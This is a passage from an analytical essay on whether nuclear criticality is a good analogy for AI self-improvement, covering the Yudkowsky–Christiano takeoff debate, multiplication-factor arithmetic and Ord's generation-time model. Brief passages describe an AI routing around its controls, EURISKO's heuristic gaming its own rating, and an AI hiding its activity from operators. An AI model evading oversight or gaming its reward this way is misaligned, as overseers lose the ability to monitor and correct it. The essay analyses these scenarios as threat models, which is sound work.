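In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Christiano, who had argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that this did not imply a smooth change in results, and again cited the pile. One reader objected that the pile was a poor comparison because it involves two quantities, the amount of uranium, which determines k, and the number of neutrons, which grows explosively. The simplest models of self-improvement have only one quantity, intelligence, which both makes the improvements and grows as a result.

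Fermi could set k with a control rod and then watch the neutrons multiply, knowing that they would hardly change k during the run. In Grace's description of the AI version, people add intelligence to a pile of intelligence until it starts a chain reaction of improvements. But each improvement adds more intelligence to the pile, as though every neutron turned into another uranium brick. This difference is a serious problem for the analogy. Neutrons also create some fuel in real piles, on a tiny scale, because uranium-238 that captures a neutron eventually becomes plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. The effect was far too small to matter in Chicago Pile-1.

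The reader suggested fire as a better comparison, because heat is both a product of burning and what makes things burn faster. Fire also has a threshold. Suppose a small fire produces heat in proportion to the square of its temperature above the surroundings and loses heat in direct proportion to that temperature difference, and the two are equal at 100 degrees. At 90 degrees the fire produces 81 units of heat and loses 90, so it cools. At 110 degrees it produces 121 and loses 110, so it gets hotter.

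The fire and uranium analogies differ on what could set off an intelligence explosion. A match can light a cold log, but adding neutrons to a subcritical pile will not make it critical. If AI is like fire, one large push from human researchers might start a process that continues without them, but if it is like a pile with k fixed below one, new improvements would dwindle after the push ended.

Fire is also an imperfect model, because a log that fails to catch loses its heat, while an AI that stops improving keeps its abilities. The nuclear pile fits better on this point if neutrons represent new improvements rather than intelligence itself, since the flow of improvements can then stop without reducing capability.

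One way to repair the analogy is to treat the computing power and algorithms that exist at a given time as the pile, which sets k, and the flow of improvements as the neutrons, which multiply. Computing power fits well as part of the pile, since people add chips from outside much as Fermi's crew added layers. Algorithms are harder to fit in, because a better algorithm is both an improvement and a permanent addition to the pile.

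Permanence also makes it unclear when to stop counting. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a model in which AI research labour equals computing power multiplied by efficiency. With the same chips, a 1 percent gain in efficiency provides 1 percent more labour from then on. Suppose a laboratory's AI makes 50 such improvements a year, and that 1 percent more labour produces 1 percent more improvements. One improvement then causes half an extra improvement in the first year and a whole one within two years, not counting any that the extra improvements cause. k could therefore be 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the count stops after one year or two. If improvements never became obsolete and new ones never got harder to find, k would exceed one in any laboratory once the count ran long enough.

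AI research may never die out the way a chain reaction in a pile can. *Why AI may not foom* notes that many people solve problems by thinking about them for longer, and predicts that an AI without an immediate insight would fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search. This search would keep producing occasional improvements at any value of k, just as some uranium nuclei split spontaneously.

The premise that improvements have an average rate still holds, but less strongly than it does for uranium. Given a unit and a cut-off date, someone could in principle calculate an average k for a laboratory, but it would describe the research during that period, and each new algorithm could change it. The repaired analogy is therefore most useful over short periods, when algorithms have not changed much. Most mathematical models of longer periods drop k and use a single variable for capability, whose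 growth depends on its current level.

### Critical mass and control rods

Another reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts wondered whether intelligence had a critical mass and whether anyone could calculate it. Even for uranium, the critical mass depends on shape, surroundings, purity and density. In *Critical mass*, a historian's essay on the term, Wellerstein (2015) gives about 50 kilograms for a bare, solid sphere of uranium-235. A heavy casing that reflects neutrons back inside reduces the amount needed for a bomb to between 10 and 15 kilograms, and uranium dissolved in water needs much less. But more than 50 kilograms can be safe as a hollow sphere, or if it contains a material that absorbs neutrons. Impurities such as uranium-238 raise the critical mass, while compression lowers it. The Nagasaki bomb contained only 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, which was not critical until explosives squeezed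 it to about two and a half times its normal density.

Wellerstein prefers the terms "critical assembly" and "critical system" because the threshold depends on the whole arrangement. This is probably true of AI too. The same model might be subcritical in a laboratory where it can only suggest ideas, and supercritical in one where it can also write the code, run the experiments and use a large supply of chips. Testing the model's intelligence alone could not show which side of the threshold it was on.

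This also means a system could cross the threshold without anyone making the AI smarter. The physicist Louis Slotin died after his screwdriver slipped and a reflector dropped onto a plutonium core, which briefly made it critical although the amount of plutonium had not changed. In AI research, giving an existing model more computing power or removing a human approval step might similarly raise k.

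The control rods are a less reassuring part of the comparison because an AI might look for a way around its controls, whereas uranium does not push a rod back out. Yudkowsky expected such an agent to compare the available routes to improvement and choose the one that required the fewest resources, so if one route were blocked, it might just take another.

This makes it harder to predict what a restriction would do to k. Suppose k is 1.2 and half of it comes from using more chips. If the supply of chips ends and nothing else changes, k falls to 0.6. But an AI, or the company that runs it, could put the effort it had spent on chips into finding better algorithms, and k might end up at 0.9 or even 1.1. How far k recovers depends on how many good alternatives exist.

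Even a fairly simple program can defeat a control without any wish to escape. One of EURISKO's heuristics received a very high rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat had to add a small piece of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

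## How abrupt the change at one is

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued in an online chat room about how suddenly AI would take off. Yudkowsky had begun with his reactions to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which forecasts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Christiano expected merely powerful AI to change the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky thought the nuclear pile showed why this might not happen.

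### Mediocre before great

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the essay's passage on self-improvement. Christiano agreed that AI which develops better AI would lead to runaway growth. But he expected AI that speeds up AI research slightly to come first, then AI that speeds it up significantly, and only then AI that speeds it up radically. He knew the opposing argument that some systems "fizzle out" after a few improvements while others keep going. He saw this as another version of the idea that powerful AI depends on a secret ingredient which weaker AI lacks, and he doubted that there was one.

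Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of self-improvement don't behave this way, because multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give hugely different output. He granted that an almost-critical pile existed before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier". He also objected that Christiano tacitly took "before" to mean five years before, when it could just as well mean five days. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might similarly be mediocre at improving itself a month, or possibly an hour, before it became great at it.

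Fermi chose how quickly the pile passed k = 1 on 2 December 1942. The decisive withdrawal of the rod came only minutes after the trace had last levelled off, which is even more favourable to Yudkowsky's argument than the hour he cites. But Fermi's crew had spent weeks raising k by adding layers, and they could have spent another week on the last foot of rod. The hour therefore measures how quickly people moved k past one, not how sharply the pile responded.

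### The arithmetic of 0.999 and 1.001

Suppose an external source adds one event per generation, and each event causes k events in the next. After n generations, the level of activity is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1)

When k is exactly one, every term in the sum is one and the level is simply n.

| Generations | Level at k = 0.999 | Level at k = 1 | Level at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
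| 10 | 9.96 | 10 | 10.05 |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 22 million |

The huge gap Yudkowsky describes is in the bottom row. The two levels differ by less than one percent after ten generations, and by a factor of less than three after a thousand. The gap becomes large only when the number of generations is much greater than 1/|k − 1|, which is 1,000 for both of his values. For factors of 0.9 and 1.1, 1/|k − 1| is 10, so the levels separate much sooner. They are 6.5 and 16 after ten generations, and 10 and about 138,000 after a hundred.

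Whether the difference between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 matters depends on how many generations there are. Ten thousand generations would take 27 years at one a day, but only a week at one a minute. In Chicago Pile-1, which had a factor of 1.0006, the reaction rate took about 1,700 generations to multiply by 2.7, but each generation was so short that this took only about two minutes. If a generation in AI research means training a new model, there may never be enough generations for such small differences to show.

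The table also holds k fixed, whereas in a real approach to criticality k is rising. Suppose k starts at 0.9, with the level settled at 10, and rises by 0.001 every generation. The level reaches about 16 when k is 0.95, 39 when k is one, 250 at 1.05 and 9,600 at 1.1. Growth speeds up enormously over this range, but there is no jump when k crosses one. The level rises by 0.96 in the generation just before k reaches one, then by 1 and 1.04 in the next two, so someone watching only the level couldn't tell that k had crossed one.

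The rate of growth also changes smoothly across the threshold. Without a source, activity shrinks by 0.1% per generation when k is 0.999 and grows by 0.1% when k is 1.001. Doubling takes about 693 generations at 1.001, 70 at 1.01, 7 at 1.1 and one at 2. The first system above the threshold would therefore grow slowly, unless its generations were very short or k had jumped well past one in a single step.

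### How active a pile is below one

Yudkowsky's comparison also makes subcritical reactions seem less active than they are. For k below one, the level in the formula settles at 1/(1 − k). *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook for reactor staff, gives an example with a k of 0.6 and a source of 100 neutrons per generation. The total rises from 100 to 160, then 196 and 218, and levels off at 250 after about ten generations. The uranium has multiplied the 100 neutrons from the source by 2.5.

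Lecture notes from nuceng.ca (2004) compare the reactor core to an amplifier and show that the same increase in k has a bigger effect the closer the core already is to critical. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the multiplication from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes it from 5 to 10. The core also responds more slowly as k approaches one. The neutron level takes ln(0.01)/ln(k) generations to come within one percent of its final value, according to the formula in *Subcritical Multiplication*, an online guide to reactor physics.

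| k | Final level, as a multiple of the source | Generations needed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

Chicago Pile-1's activity rose about 300-fold between the 15th layer and the 54th, before the pile reached critical size. Grace's description of a pile that goes from "essentially inert" to extremely reactive fits a bomb better than it fits Fermi's pile, because a bomb's makers use explosives to assemble it almost instantly.

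Reactor operators still locate the threshold much as Fermi did, by plotting the reciprocal of the multiplication. In one exercise in the DOE handbook, the count rate starts at 50 per second and rises to 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and 500 as the rods are withdrawn two inches at a time. The first two inches add only 5 counts per second, while the last two add 308. But the reciprocal, which is the initial rate divided by each new rate, falls fairly steadily from 1 to 0.1, and a line through the points reaches zero at about 13 inches, where the reactor would become critical.

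Suppose human researchers act as the source, producing a steady flow of improvements to AI, and each improvement leads the AI to contribute k more. Total progress is then 1/(1 − k) times what the humans would achieve alone. Christiano told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. In this model, that happens when k is 0.5, halfway to the threshold.

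If k rises without jumping, it must pass through all these values before it reaches one, so Christiano is right about the order of events. How long the warning lasts depends on how fast k rises. If it rises by 0.1 a year after research has doubled in speed, people would see speed-ups of 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times over the next four years and reach the threshold in the fifth. If it rises by 0.1 a month, they would reach the threshold in five months.

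The visible speed-up might also lag behind k, because a loop close to the threshold takes many generations to settle. In the earlier example, where k rose by 0.001 per generation, the level was 16 when k reached 0.95, although it would have settled at 20 if k had stopped there. A laboratory that calculated k from its current speed-up would have estimated about 0.94. This small error grows near the threshold. When k reached one, the level was still only 39, which would suggest a k of 0.974.

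An AI laboratory could make the same plot as a reactor operator, but it would have less reason to trust the extrapolation. If research ran at 1.5 times the human speed one year, twice the next and three times the year after, the reciprocals would be 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33, and a straight line through them would reach zero two years later. The operator can measure how far the rods have moved and knows what else affects the reactor, but nobody has a comparable scale for AI, and there is no particular reason to expect k to rise in a straight line. Reported speed-ups of AI research are also hard to interpret.

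### Humans plus feedback

A reader of the debate thought that Christiano was talking about continuous changes and Yudkowsky about discrete ones, when a single model can contain both. The reader proposed an equation in which humans improve AI at a constant rate h, and AI adds r times its own current level, a:

rate of improvement = h + r × a

While a is small, h supplies nearly all the progress and the level rises in almost a straight line. Later the AI's term is much larger and growth is close to exponential. A chart of the level might appear to have two separate phases with a turning point between them.

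Starting from zero, the solution is a = (h/r)(eʳᵗ − 1), where t is the time elapsed. Suppose humans add one unit a year and r is 0.1 per year. The level is 1.05 after one year, 17 after ten and 191 after thirty, while humans alone would have reached 1, 10 and 30. The AI's contribution equals the humans' after about seven years, and progress is then twice as fast as it was at the start. The rate of improvement grows by 10.5 percent every year, including that one, so it doesn't jump when the two contributions become equal.

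The pile follows the same equation if a is the number of neutrons and r is (k − 1) divided by the length of a generation. The threshold at k = 1 is then a threshold at r = 0. When r is negative, the number of neutrons levels off. When r is zero, the source makes it grow linearly, and when r is positive, it grows exponentially. The long-run behaviour still changes at the threshold, but the equation contains no jump.

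The analogy has a problem, because r can be negative in a pile, where neutrons disappear, but an AI usually keeps its abilities. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says this difference made the criticality metaphor confusing to him. AI has no equivalent to the loss of neutrons, he argues, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is critical in some sense. In the equation, even a tiny positive r eventually produces exponential growth.

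Alexander's point weakens the claim that AI research is now far below a threshold and will one day cross it. He understood Christiano to mean that the loop had already started with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and more broadly with all human economic progress. On that view, better AI would speed up a loop that was already running. But Alexander's argument depends on the word "consistently", because the equation keeps r fixed, as though the hundredth improvement were as easy to find as the first. If improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, r falls and growth can become very slow even though nothing is lost.

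Christiano used similar reasoning to argue that AI would take over from human researchers when it could improve itself about as fast as they could improve it. If human-led research doubled AI's abilities in a year, AI would take over when it could double them in about a year, rather than in ten seconds. He guessed that in any given kind of work, AI would take something like a year, not weeks, to double its impact after drawing level with humans. He thought culture had likewise overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

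Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what this comparison measured. Yudkowsky asked when exactly human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, which falls as methods improve. Yudkowsky replied that this would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. He also asked what would happen if AI sped up everything except the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano answered that he meant the speed of the whole field, including its bottlenecks, and that his forecast would be wrong if human gatekeepers held the field back indefinitely.

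Christiano's argument works well if AI gradually takes over the same research that humans do, because AI's speed, if it rises smoothly, must match the humans' speed before exceeding it. The argument works less well if AI can do nothing useful alone until several abilities are in place. AI could then go from no independent progress to very fast progress without ever matching the humans' speed. The equation doesn't show which case is more likely, because AI contributes from the beginning in it.

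### A threshold, a fast rise and a discontinuity

People in this debate call three different things abrupt. The first is a threshold in long-run behaviour, like the pile's at k = 1. The second is a large increase in a short time. The third is a discontinuity in a technology's record, a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Any of them can occur without the others.

Chicago Pile-1 crossed the threshold without an abrupt jump in power. It ended its first run at half a watt, which was not a record output. Its power didn't have to rise quickly either, since with k barely above one, its activity took hours to grow noticeably. This somewhat undercuts Yudkowsky's remark that nuclear systems built before the first critical pile produced little net power, because that pile produced very little too. It was important because its operators could let the power keep rising.

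A fast rise doesn't need a threshold. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the dish within hours. Each bacterium becomes two, so k is 2 the whole time. When the colony seems to appear from nowhere, its growth hasn't crossed a threshold; there are just enough bacteria for people to see.

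Christiano's own forecast would also feel abrupt. He described AI research in which the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. If it kept halving, the fifth doubling would take about three weeks and infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, a pattern called singular growth. Real growth would hit some limit first, but even smooth growth could leave people very little time to react.

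The nuclear example is most misleading about discontinuities, because people can easily credit the chain reaction with the atomic bomb's leap in power over TNT. Grace treats the two separately, but she considered whether the need for a critical mass might explain why no weak nuclear weapons came between TNT and the atomic bomb. She rejected this as the main explanation. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium was important until physicists discovered fission in 1938, so critical mass could not have held anyone back for more than about seven years. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily in power over those years, they would have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

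The AI equivalent of switching from chemical to nuclear energy would be a new method that was vastly better than the old ones from the day it first worked. Such a method might exist, but a multiplication factor passing one is not evidence that it does.

In a Facebook reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace wrote that by "discontinuity" she usually means one system doing much better than a previous one. She saw no reason to care about a jump during the training of a single system unless the finished system was far ahead of earlier ones. By the same test, if the first AI above the threshold has a k of 1.001 and begins only slightly ahead of its rivals, it will not cause a discontinuity on the day it crosses. It might cause one later if it improves by itself for long enough while its rivals do not improve.

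Whether a record shows a jump also depends on what it measures. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Its IQ triples in both years, but a record of its effects on society would show a jump only in the later one.

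Yudkowsky gave a more sinister example. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators would avoid doing anything suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that could hide everything might go ahead. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behaviour, even if the AI had never improved itself. This is a reasonable argument for expecting surprises, but the pile doesn't support it, because the pile is evidence only about feedback and these surprises would come from how the world responds to a given level of ability.

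Christiano and Yudkowsky had different measures of progress in mind. Christiano was willing to predict economic output, revenue or test performance, and he expected them all to improve fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone, partly because he thought regulators would keep useful AI off the market. In that case, economic growth could stay smooth while laboratories crossed any number of thresholds. Growth might therefore not give the warning Christiano expects, even if AI research accelerates as gradually as he thinks.

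### A month or a day

Christiano's best argument against a sudden explosion assumes that self-improvement can run away. He told Yudkowsky that if an AI could run away in a day, a system built years earlier could have run away in a month, and would have done so first. The arithmetic of k supports this argument as long as k rises gradually. A system with a k of 1.01 takes 70 generations to double its activity, and a laboratory slowly raising k will reach 1.01 long before it reaches 2.

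For the explosion to be sudden, k has to jump across the slow region. Christiano accepted that this could happen in one case. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. The equivalent in a pile would be building far past the critical size with the rods in and then pulling them all out at once. Fermi's crew had stopped about one layer past critical, so their k could never go far above one.

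Yudkowsky described another way this could happen in his comments on the essay. A company has been using an AI to help with a dozen other experiments. It then sets the next version to work on its own design, gets a much better AI, and is excited enough to give it ten times as much computing power. Both changes raise k, and neither has anything to do with gradual improvement. He presented this as one possibility among many, meant only to show that a technology can improve smoothly without its effects doing the same. The example does show that, but not that companies are likely to leave such large and easy gains untouched until the last moment.

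Alexander doubted that a takeoff would be sudden. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this would require AI to help research a little, then improve for a long time without helping any more, and then become superintelligent. He thought this was a more specific prediction than Christiano's and needed its own evidence. He guessed that in some laboratories interns already do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for a few problems, so there must be levels of ability that can do two-thirds of AI research but not all of it. If so, the human labour needed for each breakthrough could shrink gradually to 0.001 hours, and removing that last fraction of an hour would make little difference.

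The last step in that argument is weaker than the rest. In the illustration with human researchers as the source, cutting the human share of progress from 50 percent to 10 percent raises the speed-up from 2 times to 10 times, and cutting the share to 1 percent raises the speed-up to 100 times. The last of the human work matters a great deal if everything else has to wait for it, but very little if the AI can carry on without it.

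Events since 2021 fit Christiano's prediction in the debate that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, and that these would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex either stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, and the company's developers were still checking the results. Mediocre help with AI research has therefore lasted for years, far longer than Yudkowsky's month. It could still end quickly, because nobody knows how close k is to one or how fast it is rising.

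## How long each cycle takes

Because k measures growth per generation, an AI with a k slightly above one could be easy or impossible to keep up with, depending on how long its cycles take. In *Delayed Neutrons*, a paper on governing self-improving AI, Pesce (2026) noted that money growing by 7 percent a year doubles in about a decade, while anything growing by 7 percent a minute doubles in about ten minutes. Fermi could keep up with his pile because a few of its neutrons were released late, which lengthened the average generation.

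### Late neutrons

A prompt neutron causes another fission within about a thousandth of a second. A few of the fragments left by a fission release one more neutron when they decay, called a delayed neutron. Physicists sort these fragments into six groups by half-life. *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook* (Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan, 2019) gives the slowest group a half-life of 55.6 seconds. For uranium-235, delayed neutrons make up 0.65 percent of all neutrons, according to DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*.

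Such a small share matters because the delay is so long. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on Canadian heavy-water reactors, gives prompt neutrons a generation time of 0.001 seconds and delayed neutrons an average of almost 13 seconds. The average for all neutrons is then

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

The delayed neutrons are fewer than one in 150, but they make the average generation about 85 times longer.

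A reactor's power grows by a factor of 2.7 in roughly the average generation time divided by k − 1. For Chicago Pile-1, this is 0.085/0.0006, or about 140 seconds, close to the two minutes Fermi reported. The doubling time is about 100 seconds. Smyth's official account wrongly explains "relaxation time" as the time to double, so the popular story's mistake may have begun there.

With prompt neutrons alone and the same excess of 0.0006, the pile's power would have doubled in about 1.2 seconds. Yudkowsky put this figure at a tenth of a second, which would be right for a prompt generation of about a ten-thousandth of a second, typical of reactors cooled with ordinary water. Neutrons last longer in the graphite of Fermi's pile because it absorbs fewer of them, so about a second is probably the better estimate. Even at this slower rate, the operators would have had little time to react, since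 the power would have doubled more than 80 times in the 100 seconds that the real pile needed to double once.

The pile's k was about 0.994 counting only prompt neutrons. Yudkowsky's figure is slightly higher because he rounds the delayed share to 0.6 percent. The prompt neutrons alone were therefore subcritical, and the reaction continued because delayed neutrons kept starting new chains. Each delayed neutron started a chain of about 170 neutrons that died away in a fraction of a second. The unstable fragments from that chain's fissions released about 1.1 new delayed neutrons roughly 13 seconds later. The reaction therefore grew by about 10 percent every 13 seconds, and it could not grow faster because the delayed neutrons appeared only when the fragments decayed.

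This made the pile easy to run. Fermi wrote that an operator could hold it at a constant level by occasionally moving a rod one or two centimetres, mostly to correct for changes in air pressure.

### The margin between slow and fast

A pile fuelled by uranium-235 becomes prompt critical at a k of about 1.0065, meaning that it can sustain a chain reaction without its delayed neutrons. A training text from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives the example of a reactor with a k of 1.012. If all its neutrons were prompt, its power would rise more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500 million-fold in a tenth of a second.

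In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that real problems can have a very narrow useful range. A reactor produces almost nothing useful until its operators bring k up to one, and then, "if you go 0.65 percent further, it explodes." Fermi knew where the range ended and used only about a tenth of it. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagined an unknown effect raising his k from 1.0006 to 1.02 faster than anyone could react, which they thought would have left Chicago with an exclusion zone. They cited the Castle Bravo bomb test as evidence that nuclear physicists do meet such surprises. The bomb was three times as powerful as its designers expected because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in its fuel was inert.

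Raising k to 0.65 percent above 1 takes a reactor from slow growth to very fast growth, but doesn't make it a bomb. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Baker, Bistline and colleagues, 1945) describes a deliberate test of this at Los Alamos in early 1945. The experimenters dropped a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly, which made the whole thing prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second. The number of neutrons rose by a factor of up to a trillion, and one burst warmed the material by more than 6°C. If the slug had stuck in the middle, they expected an explosion equal to a few ounces of high explosive. Some research reactors can also routinely pulse above prompt critical, because their fuel lowers k as it heats up. But Pesce cites the standard account of the Chernobyl disaster, in which a reactor went prompt critical and its design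 did nothing to limit the reaction.

Producing a useful amount of power also doesn't require a k close to the dangerous value. Ten days after the first run, Fermi's group raised the same pile to about 200 watts, 400 times the original level, by letting the power grow for longer before bringing k back to one. They stopped there only to limit the radiation outside the building.

In the Los Alamos experiment, only gravity could end the reaction fast enough. The experimenters pressed a button to drop the slug and could not intervene once it was falling, so they had to arrange in advance for the reaction to stop. The operators of an AI would have to do the same if its cycles were much faster than they could react.

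### Quick and slow improvements

Improvements that an AI can reinvest at once correspond to prompt neutrons, and improvements that need new chip factories correspond to delayed neutrons. Two AI projects with the same k can therefore grow at very different speeds. The AI in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario is prompt critical, so it does not have to wait for new factories.

Suppose each improvement leads to 1.2 further improvements on average. Some of these arrive after a week, because they need only a software change, and the rest take a year.

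| Caused after a week | Caused after a year | Growth in the flow of improvements per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.6-fold |
| 1.05 | 0.15 | 19-fold |

The top row resembles Fermi's pile because growth has to wait for the slow improvements. In the bottom row, the project is prompt critical because the quick improvements sustain themselves, and it would keep growing even if the slow ones stopped. Since k is 1.2 in every row, knowing k is not enough to tell a project that would grow by a third in a year from one that would grow 19-fold.

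The table also shows that the margin above one can be wide. It is narrow in uranium because so few neutrons are delayed. In the top row, three-quarters of the improvements are slow, so if both kinds increased in proportion, k would have to reach 4 before the quick ones could sustain themselves. The width of the margin for AI is unknown, and it can't be inferred from uranium's 0.65 percent.

But the margin in AI can also shrink. The delayed share in a uranium pile depends on the fuel, and operators can rely on it to stay the same from one day to the next. An AI that learned to get from better software the gains it once needed new chips for would move down the table, even if k didn't change.

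The comparison also fails in a way that makes AI look slower. Most neutrons are prompt, and the rest are delayed. A better algorithm may have to go through several slow steps in sequence, including experiments, a training run and safety tests, before it helps anyone find the next one. If every improvement required a six-month training run, none would be quick, however fast the AI did the rest of the work.

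### Cycles that cannot shrink to nothing

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that most people modelling self-improvement have neglected the length of a cycle. Ord calls this the generation time, a term used for population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and defines it as the time AI takes to go once round the feedback loop. Most earlier models use equations in which improvement is continuous, as though each gain instantly helped to produce the next. This is reasonable for a microphone too near a loudspeaker, where the sound builds up in steps too short to hear. Ord considers it less reasonable for AI, where a step may last months or years.

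Whether improvement is continuous or comes in cycles matters most for singular growth, in which modeled capability becomes infinite at a finite date. In one such model, capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If improvement is continuous, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If each gain arrives only at the end of a one-year cycle, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. It grows extremely fast but remains finite after any number of cycles.

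The proof is short. If no cycle can take less than some minimum time, say a day, then at most 365 cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after any number of years is finite too, however large the gains are. For growth to be singular, infinitely many cycles must fit into a finite time. Ord's theorem says that this happens when two conditions are both true:

- the lengths of all the cycles, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite time
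- the gains from all the cycles add up to more than any finite amount

Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if they shrink fast enough. If the first cycle takes half a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, the total is one year, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Cycles lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also get as short as anyone likes, but their sum grows without limit. The first ten thousand take almost ten years.

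Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster and takes two years to double their speed. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. The right-hand column below changes the model so that no doubling can take less than a month.

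| Years since the start | Speed if cycles keep halving | Speed if no cycle is shorter than a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 |
| 5 | – | about 260,000 |

Ord considered it highly unlikely that generation times could be brought arbitrarily close to zero, so real growth should eventually resemble the right-hand column. The two columns are identical for almost four years, so nobody could tell them apart during that time by watching the speed. The limit on generation times rules out infinite speed, but a computer that becomes 4,000 times faster every year would still be a concern.

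The theorem is correct, but whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Two of Ord's own examples show this if the first cycle in each lasts a year. In one, the cycles last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, capability has more than 600 digits after four cycles, or about two years, yet the growth is not singular. In the other, the cycles shrink very slightly faster and add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to capability. This growth is singular, but capability takes a million cycles, or about 13 years, to rise by 14 points, and about a century to reach infinity.

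Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every cycle lasts a year, and successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3, the same figures Christiano used to describe accelerating research. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would approach zero even though each cycle still lasted a year. Falling doubling times therefore show that growth is faster than exponential, but not that cycles are getting shorter or that capability would become infinite in a finite time.

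### From seconds to decades

AI research contains loops of very different lengths. The shortest in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, in which an AI rewrites its own scaffold (the software that gives a model instructions and tools), takes seconds. Improving the main training run of a new model takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light takes decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* ranks the loops in a similar order, with software the quickest and building chip factories the slowest, and predicts that AI will automate them in roughly that order.

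Ord argues that the short loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so a loop that takes seconds doesn't show that AI can already improve at machine speed. A model that keeps rewriting its scaffold will find some improvements, but they will soon run out because the model itself stays the same. This loop is very fast, but its k is well below one. The months-long loop has a better chance of a k above one because it changes the model, but people would have time to watch it.

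Ord used these points to forecast how an explosion might go. At first AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally AI approaches some ceiling and levels off. The forecast depends on every cycle improving AI by the same proportion, however long the cycle lasts. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would be only linear once the cycles reached their minimum length.

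This forecast depends heavily on the minimum cycle length. Suppose each cycle makes AI 20 percent more capable. In one year, AI would become 20 percent more capable if a cycle took a year, almost 9 times as capable if it took a month, and about 13,000 times as capable if it took a week. Ord gave reasons to expect a minimum but did not estimate it, so the forecast describes the shape of an explosion without specifying its speed.

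In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He also warned against assuming that the absence of an explosion means safety. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its ordinary shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Lawmakers, safety researchers and the public would have about five weeks to deal with progress that used to take a year.

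The premise that each cycle is fast compared with human reactions depends on who is reacting. Fermi needed a few minutes with a slide rule. Pesce points out that parliaments take years to amend laws and that courts act only after the harm. A three-month cycle would give an engineer plenty of time to look at the results, but a legislature might take ten cycles to pass a law.

The size of each step matters too. The neutrons in Fermi's pile increased by a tiny fraction in each generation, so he could notice a problem many generations before it became dangerous. A new AI model might be a large advance on the last one, and Ord worried that bigger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from models of intermediate power. If a single cycle could take AI from manageable to dangerous, even a six-month cycle would provide little safety.

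### Which delays AI could shorten

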